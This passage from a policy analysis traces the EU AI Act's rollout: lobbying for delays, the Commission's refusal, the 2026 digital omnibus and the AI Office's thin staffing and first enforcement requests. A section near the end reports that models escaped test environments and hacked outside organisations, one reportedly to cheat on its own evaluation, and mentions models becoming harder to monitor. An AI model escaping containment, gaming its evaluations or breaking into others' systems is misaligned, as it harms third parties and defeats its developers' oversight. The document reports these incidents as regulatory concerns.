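In a message to participants quoted by LexisNexis (2025), the AI Office attributed the extension to longer feedback rounds "as requested by all stakeholders" and a four-week consultation on the guidelines. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers get confirmation of delays to EU code of practice*, wrote that the Commission delayed the Code to align it with the guidelines and to secure the support of the major AI companies amid pressure from the US government. Caroli and Uuk wrote that the drafters had spent the last two months trying to accommodate industry's concerns as far as possible. Uuk's employer, the Future of Life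 Institute, took part in the drafting and wanted a strict Code, so he was well informed but not impartial.

The drafting calendar fits these accounts. After comments closed on the first draft, the chairs took three weeks to publish the next one. They took eight weeks after comments closed on the second draft, and almost fifteen after the third. Something made the last round much harder than the others, and the US letter and the threats not to sign both came during it or just before.

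Industry wasn't the only cause of the delay. The chairs were already about three weeks behind schedule when they published the third draft in March, before the US wrote its letter. *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the scientific publishers' association STM, reports that rightsholders were unhappy too and that Spain wanted a comprehensive revision of the draft. CCIA Europe's Boniface de Champris told Politico that debates outside the Act's agreed scope had used up months.

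Industry objections therefore probably caused much of the delay, but there is no evidence that companies stalled on purpose. A company that thinks a draft is bad will naturally ask for changes, and changes take time. The charge of inconsistency also fits some of the petitioners better than others. CCIA Europe had complained in December that the drafting was rushed, asked for a substantially different text in May and then, in June, gave the missing text as a reason to postpone the law. Nothing suggests that Carrefour or Ravensburger had anything to do with the drafting.

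#### Whether a year without fines was enough

Even without a pause, providers of new models faced no fines until 2 August 2026, 388 days after the Code came out. Every model on sale when the Champions letter appeared already had two years to comply, so the requested pause would mainly have affected newer ones.

Providers that signed the Code also got a year of leniency. On 30 June the Commission told the member states about this grace period, citing "delays and technical challenges", according to a presentation described in *AI model providers signing EU code of practice to get grace period* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission eventually promised signatories that it would not "reproach them for violating the AI Act", as quoted on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025).

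The year without fines gave companies that only needed time to read the Code and adjust most of what they had asked for, and it was roughly the grace period Google had wanted. But the duties still applied during that year. A careful legal department will want the company to obey the law from the first day, whatever the regulator can do, and customers can require compliance in their contracts. If the year fell short of the Champions' request, it was mostly because it did nothing for signatories who hoped the rules would be simpler by the time they applied.

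### The opposing letters

The largest counter-appeal, EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), came on 9 July with the support of 43 organisations, including Amnesty International, the consumer organisation BEUC and The Future Society, as well as nine academics. It addressed three of the four commissioners who had received the Champions letter, leaving out von der Leyen. The Commission had already refused a pause, and the letter was aimed mainly at the digital omnibus it was preparing for later in the year.

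They argued that nobody had produced credible evidence that deregulation was needed. As a precedent, they cited the EU's first omnibus, on sustainability, which had gone further than its stated aims and prompted an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. They called it "especially regrettable" that industry cited late standards when, they said, industry was mainly responsible for the delay. The letter offers little support for that claim beyond a reference to earlier work by Corporate Europe Observatory, and the claim concerns the standards for high-risk systems, not the Code.

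The campaigners defended the Act as a protection for fundamental rights and consumers. Like the business leaders, they did not discuss whether anyone could test a model for dangerous capabilities. Among the opponents of a delay, the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton came closest to that question. Storyboard18 reported that they warned against watering down the Act and called independent testing essential.

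Some politicians who had worked on the Act worried more about its credibility. According to CEPA's *The Washington Effect*, Margrethe Vestager, the former commissioner who had steered the Act through negotiation, thought that reopening the text "way too soon" would damage public trust. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told a conference organised by the privacy association IAPP that a delay was acceptable, but that a long one would deprive the Act of the momentum it needed.

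### The Commission's refusal

For most of June the Commission gave mixed signals. Lucilla Sioli, who heads the AI Office, said the August deadline "will stand and be enforced". Virkkunen had not ruled out postponing parts of the Act, and a spokesperson told IAPP that "all options remain open". CEPA, a think tank, thought the most likely outcome was a delay of 12 to 24 months for both the model rules and the high-risk rules.

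On 4 July, the day after the Champions letter, a Bloomberg journalist asked the Commission when it would say yes or no. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered that there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause", according to the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025).

He said the deadlines were in a legal text that the Parliament and the member states had adopted, so there was "very little we can do about it". He did not argue that the timetable was reasonable or that the companies were wrong about the missing guidance. He was right about August as a matter of procedure, because the Commission can propose a change to a law but can't make one alone, and 29 days were left. The digital omnibus later took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. Anyone who wanted to postpone the model rules by legislation needed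 to persuade the Commission by early 2025, before most of these letters were written.

Regnier refused to delay the law, but he said the Commission could discuss when signatories would have to start applying the Code, with the end of 2025 under consideration, and that the omnibus could deal with administrative burdens. He also said there would be "no grace period", although the Commission had described one in a presentation to governments four days earlier. The two statements are consistent only if he was referring to the legal duties and the presentation was about how strictly the AI Office would treat signatories.

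Regnier was less firm about high-risk systems. Another journalist reminded him that Virkkunen had just told Politico she would decide on a pause the following month, depending on the standards. He did not contradict her. He listed August 2026 among the fixed legal deadlines, but the omnibus later moved that date.

### What happened on 2 August 2025

The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule. The day before, the Commission announced that it and the member states had confirmed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, 2025). The guidelines and the template for training-data summaries were also out by then. CCIA Europe could have called all three documents missing on 26 June. They were available before the duties began, but providers had only days or weeks to read them.

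The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act* notes that the Act's general provisions on penalties took effect on the same date, except for Article 101, which covers fines for model providers. No one who had asked for a pause in the model rules got one. Mistral, whose chief executive had asked for two more years, was among the first companies to sign the Code. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirmed that the AI Office's power to enforce the rules began on 2 August 2026, the date the legislators had set.

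## What the digital omnibus delayed and what it left in force

When the Commission refused to pause the AI Act in July 2025, it was already preparing a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It published the part on AI, the digital omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, and it became law eight months later. The omnibus gave companies 12 to 16 more months to comply with the rules for most high-risk AI systems, but no extra time for general-purpose models.

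### From proposal to law

The European Commission's proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), followed consultations from April to October 2025. A call for evidence on the whole digital package drew 513 responses, and a panel of small and medium-sized businesses drew another 106. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and said there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. The claim about options is hard to accept for the delay, because the legislators later chose a different option from the Commission's.

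Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council were expected to agree in late April 2026 but did not reach a deal until 7 May. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to a dispute over products that EU safety laws already cover. The Parliament approved the text on 16 June, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. The final act, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

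The legislators finished six days before the first high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August. A company that had stopped preparing because it expected a delay was taking a risk, since its duties would have begun on the original date if the talks had continued into August.

### A deadline tied to standards

The Commission did not propose a simple postponement. It wanted the start of the high-risk rules to depend on whether companies had the tools to comply, in these steps:

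1. Harmonised standards, guidelines or other supporting documents become available.
2. The Commission confirms this in a formal decision.
3. A transition period runs, with more time for AI in regulated products.
4. The rules begin to apply.

If the Commission never took that decision, the rules would still begin on a final date. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reported that this date was December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses, such as hiring. If the Commission had confirmed in January 2027 that the standards were ready, and a six-month transition had followed, the rules for hiring software would have started in July 2027, five months earlier.

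This was a better design than the open-ended pause some associations had asked for in 2025, because slow work on the standards could delay the rules only until the final date. But companies could not have planned around an unknown start date. The Commission would also have had to decide whether an incomplete set of standards was good enough, and lobbyists would have had a strong incentive to argue that it wasn't.

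The Parliament and the Council replaced the link with fixed dates.

| Rules | Start before the omnibus | Start after the omnibus | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Machine-readable labelling of AI-generated content, by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
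| Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | – | 2 December 2026 | New rule |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | None |
| Commission's power to fine model providers | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Duties for models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 | None |

The fixed date for the listed uses gives companies the longest delay the Commission's mechanism would have allowed, and certainty about when it ends. Missing standards were the reason for the delay, but the rules will now start in December 2027 whether the standards are ready early or still missing.

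#### A delay that is partly permanent

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for listed uses will apply to systems already on the market before the new date only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The exception is AI intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

A company that starts selling a tool for ranking job applicants in November 2027 can keep offering it to private employers without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it never changes the tool substantially. The old timetable would have exempted only tools released before August 2026, so the omnibus extended the exemption to another 16 months of products. How much this matters depends on what counts as a substantial change, since companies update most software often. Older general-purpose models have no such exemption.

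The legislators also permanently reduced some duties. They moved machinery to a part of the Act where fewer of its obligations apply, and narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. Companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets can now use some of the simplified procedures for small businesses.

### What changed for model providers

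The omnibus kept the dates for the model duties but changed the supervision of companies that have them. Orrick reports that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or group. OpenAI, for example, makes both ChatGPT and the models behind it, so the AI Office supervises both. The office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It receives reports of serious incidents involving these systems, can inspect them, and can recover its costs when it establishes a breach.

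A large developer may well prefer one regulator in Brussels to 27 national ones. But national authorities will generally still supervise companies that build products on someone else's model, such as the recruitment firm whose tool is based on an OpenAI model.

Another amendment, relevant to the dispute over discrimination, lets companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health data, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias in AI models and systems. Previously, the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this. The amendment makes it easier for model providers to look for discrimination but, as Orrick notes, does not require them to.

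The Commission also proposed to give up its power to extend codes of practice to the whole EU by an implementing act. That power gave it some leverage over providers that had refused to sign the Code, such as Meta.

### The official reasons

The Commission gave three main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. Standards, guidance and other compliance tools were late. Member states had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the rules. They had also been slow to designate conformity assessment bodies, the organisations that check certain high-risk systems before sale. The Commission said these delays made compliance more expensive than expected.

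The Commission justified the delay by arguing that guidance was missing, as were some of the institutions. It did not suggest that harm from hiring software or credit scoring was speculative, and it said it wanted to keep the same level of protection.

Part of the delay arose because governments were slow to choose authorities, which isn't technically difficult. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites a European Parliament briefing showing that only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which authority would serve as their single contact point for market surveillance. The deadline was 2 August 2025.

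The late standards are a less clear-cut case, because a standard can be late when experts don't know how to measure what it covers. A standard for the accuracy of a medical device that uses AI, for example, raises real technical questions. But the Commission treated the standards as delayed, not impossible, and the legislators set dates assuming the standards would arrive.

The same reasons gave little support for delaying the model rules. The Commission listed the Code of Practice among the measures that "build clarity" about the Act, so it considered guidance for model providers to be largely in place, and the AI Office already existed. The Commission also left general-purpose models out of the delay even though the methods for testing them were among the least settled, which suggests it was not persuaded that immature science justified a delay.

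### Attempts to include general-purpose models

At least one lobbying paper tried to bring general-purpose AI models back into the omnibus. *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, a short paper in the German lobby register, supports some of the Parliament's amendments and criticises a proposal from the Council presidency, so it probably dates from 2026, when the two institutions were negotiating. It names no company or association, and its wording is not distinctive enough to identify one.

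It asked the legislators to "stop the clock" on the whole Act, "including rules for General-Purpose AI Models", until at least August 2028. All the grace periods would end on a single date. The pause would allow time for a "comprehensive, competitiveness-driven review", which it said should have accompanied the original proposal.

This went further than the business leaders' letter of July 2025. They had asked for a two-year delay before the model duties began. By 2026 the duties were in force, so legislators would have had to suspend rules that companies were already following. An August 2028 date would have put the duties three years behind the original schedule.

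The paper also says that a coordinated delay would provide "legal certainty". That is a fair point for high-risk systems, because a single date is easier to plan for than several, but it is doubtful for general-purpose models. Most of the relevant providers had signed the Code and set up ways to comply with it. Suspending their duties for a review that might change those duties would have left providers less sure what the law would eventually require.

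The author bases the case for including models on competitiveness and the convenience of a single date, and does not argue that systemic risks are speculative or that evaluations are unreliable. Nor does the author complain that guidance for models is missing, which would have been hard to do once the Code was out.

The Parliament had proposed that national authorities consider how their enforcement affects competitiveness and innovation, and the paper also asked for this to apply to the AI Office. If the legislators had agreed, a provider facing a fine could have argued that the Office had given too little weight to the effect on its business. Because this change would have lasted, it might have been worth more to a large developer than a delay.

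The author preferred the Parliament's text for the ban on AI-generated sexual images, which exempted providers with effective safety measures. The final ban also takes safeguards into account, but this shows little about the paper's influence, since the Parliament already supported the idea. The Commission's proposal included nothing like the pause for models, and the legislators did not grant it.

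Microsoft sent its paper (SG2510200022 in the register) to the German digital ministry on 20 October 2025, six days after the Commission's call for evidence closed and a month before the omnibus proposal came out. The paper is therefore plausibly about the omnibus, but the timing doesn't show whether Microsoft wanted a delay for model providers or anyone else.

### The case for the delay and the case against it

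The best argument for postponing the high-risk rules is that some companies could not have complied on time. If a product needs a certificate from an independent body and no such body exists yet for that type of product, the manufacturer can't legally sell it. Keeping the August date would have punished these companies for a failure by governments and standards bodies.

Companies also save money if they build their compliance systems after the standards are published, instead of guessing and then rebuilding. The Commission estimated that its whole proposal could save €297 million to €433 million. That is less than one euro per EU resident, so the savings alone are a weak reason to change a law that protects people's access to jobs and credit.

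Most of the harm from the delay falls on the people those rules protect. Someone rejected by a faulty hiring tool in early 2027 has fewer protections than the legislators originally promised, and so may someone rejected in 2029 if the employer uses a tool from before the new deadline. The delay also creates poor incentives. Member states that had missed their own deadline for setting up authorities voted for it in the Council, though the Commission had justified it partly by the lack of those authorities. Companies that had prepared on time gained no advantage over those that had not.

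The 43 organisations that opposed a delay in July 2025 had feared that an omnibus would go beyond its stated aims. They were partly right, because the legislators cut some duties permanently. But the legislators also added new bans and gave the AI Office more to supervise.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticised the omnibus for changing too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

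Whether that criticism is fair depends on what was wrong with the high-risk rules. If the only problem was late standards, the delay was sensible because companies needed more time. But delaying the duties until December 2027 won't make them any lighter, if their weight was the problem. Raposo's "cosmetic" is too strong for machinery manufacturers, who did get lighter duties, but a recruitment firm will face much the same requirements as before, only later. The criticism also points to the risk of a second delay, because the same arguments will apply if the standards are still unfinished in the autumn of 2027.

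### New powers and a small office

On 2 August 2026, six days after the omnibus took effect, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. It can escalate gradually, from requests for information to fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million maximum therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

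The Commission also set up a confidential channel for people working with AI companies to report violations, and a separate channel for businesses that think the provider of a model they build on is breaking the rules. It announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser on subjects including model testing and evaluation.

Few people were available to use these powers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people. Three days later, McNeil (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

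Those 38 posts may not all be available for supervising models. In its omnibus proposal, the Commission had estimated that the AI Office would need 53 posts for its new tasks, mainly supervising AI systems and running a test environment for companies, and that it could fill 15 of them with existing staff, leaving 38 to recruit. The match could be a coincidence, but if these are the same posts, the expansion covers the extra work the omnibus created and does little to strengthen the supervision of models.

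Is a unit of 36 too small? An earlier estimate in this account put outside testing of 30 new models a year, for four risks each, at 2,400 team-days. With three people in a team and 220 working days a year, the comparison is:

work: 2,400 × 3 = 7,200 person-days

staff: 36 × 220 = 7,920 person-days

The Act doesn't require the Office to test every model, and repeating every test would take nearly all of the unit's time, which is unrealistic. Checking five models a year for all four risks would take 1,200 person-days, or about 15% of the unit's time. Random or targeted checks on that scale look feasible if the unit has specialists in each field. Investigations, legal work and reading company reports would need more people. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models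 by 2030.

### What the first requests asked

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it got its powers. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He described the Office's approach before August as "very cooperative". Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

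Commissioner Henna Virkkunen described the contents in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the companies. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models:

- how they protect a model and its infrastructure from theft, whether by people or by AI
- how much access they give to external evaluators
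- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright law. These included developers that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal questions.

The second question returns to evaluators' access, on which the joint industry paper of early 2025 had drawn a red line.

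A company can answer any of these questions without a mature science of evaluation, because it knows whether it has published a data summary and what access it gave to whom. Euractiv explains that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second, stronger one and then fine the company for not replying. Judging whether a company's safeguards are good enough is harder, but the Office had not publicly reached that stage.

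### The summer incidents and the research exemption

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Stan reports that the models did so to cheat on their own evaluation. On 31 July, Anthropic said its models had hacked three other organisations during testing. Both disclosures came before the Commission could issue fines under the AI Act.

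Many people in Brussels thought the EU had been caught off guard. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to 高. The Digital SME Alliance, a small-business group that had wanted to delay the high-risk rules but not the model rules, said Europe's response "has been silence", as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* reported.

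On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that report, says the Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Virkkunen listed the topics as security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used. These are nearly the same topics as in August, so she may have been partly describing the earlier requests.

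The Commission sent further questions in November, according to a report by Maximilian Henning for the news site Rapporteur, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

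Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The main obstacle to a case is that the Act exempts research and, in general, testing before a model's release, and both incidents happened during testing. A company can argue that the model legally still counted as being in testing, even though it had broken into someone else's computers.

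The Commission can reasonably reply that the duty in Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks explicitly covers risks that come from developing a model. That wording would mean very little if events during development could not count. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's argument is stronger if the model was already on the market when the company ran the test, and weaker if it was an early version that no customer had used.

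In the omnibus proposal, the Commission promised to prioritise guidance on the research exemptions because companies had asked for it, and gave medicines and medical devices as examples. Eight months later, the first major dispute over the model rules centred on those exemptions.

### Few staff or weak science?

By autumn, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, was criticising the Commission, saying enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports his criticism and a New York Times investigation, which found that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement. The newspaper put the AI safety unit at about 40 people and said the Office was still building the technical expertise it needed. It also found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation.

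The evidence so far points to staffing, the research exemption and a deliberate preference for dialogue more than to weak science. The preference for dialogue predates the enforcement powers, and the European Commission wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". Virkkunen said some developers had received no request in August because the Commission was already in close contact with them. As long as the Commission chooses to talk first, it will open formal cases slowly, even with more staff.

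This can work well with companies that cooperate, since officials learn more from engineers who are willing to help than from hostile lawyers. But outsiders can't tell whether the talks are productive.

Too few staff and too little expertise are partly the same problem. If the Office can't judge a test for biological risks because it has no biologist who understands AI, it needs to hire one, but hiring won't help if nobody anywhere knows how to design a valid test. The New York Times' remark about know-how better fits the first case, a gap that hiring could fill.

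The Future Society, the French AI safety centre CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote an open letter to EU leaders, signed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell among others. The signatories noted that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. As Uuk reports, they asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, for example on computing power and evaluation results. Checking computing power requires access to records and people who can read them. Repeating an evaluation also requires access and people, but the Office has to explain any difference between the two results as well. A company could blame the test format or the prompts for the difference, and with the methods of 2026 it would sometimes be right.

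Weak science could hold enforcement back there. The Commission's November question about monitoring raises a similar difficulty. If new models are harder to monitor, more inspectors will not be enough, because the companies themselves may not know what their models are doing.
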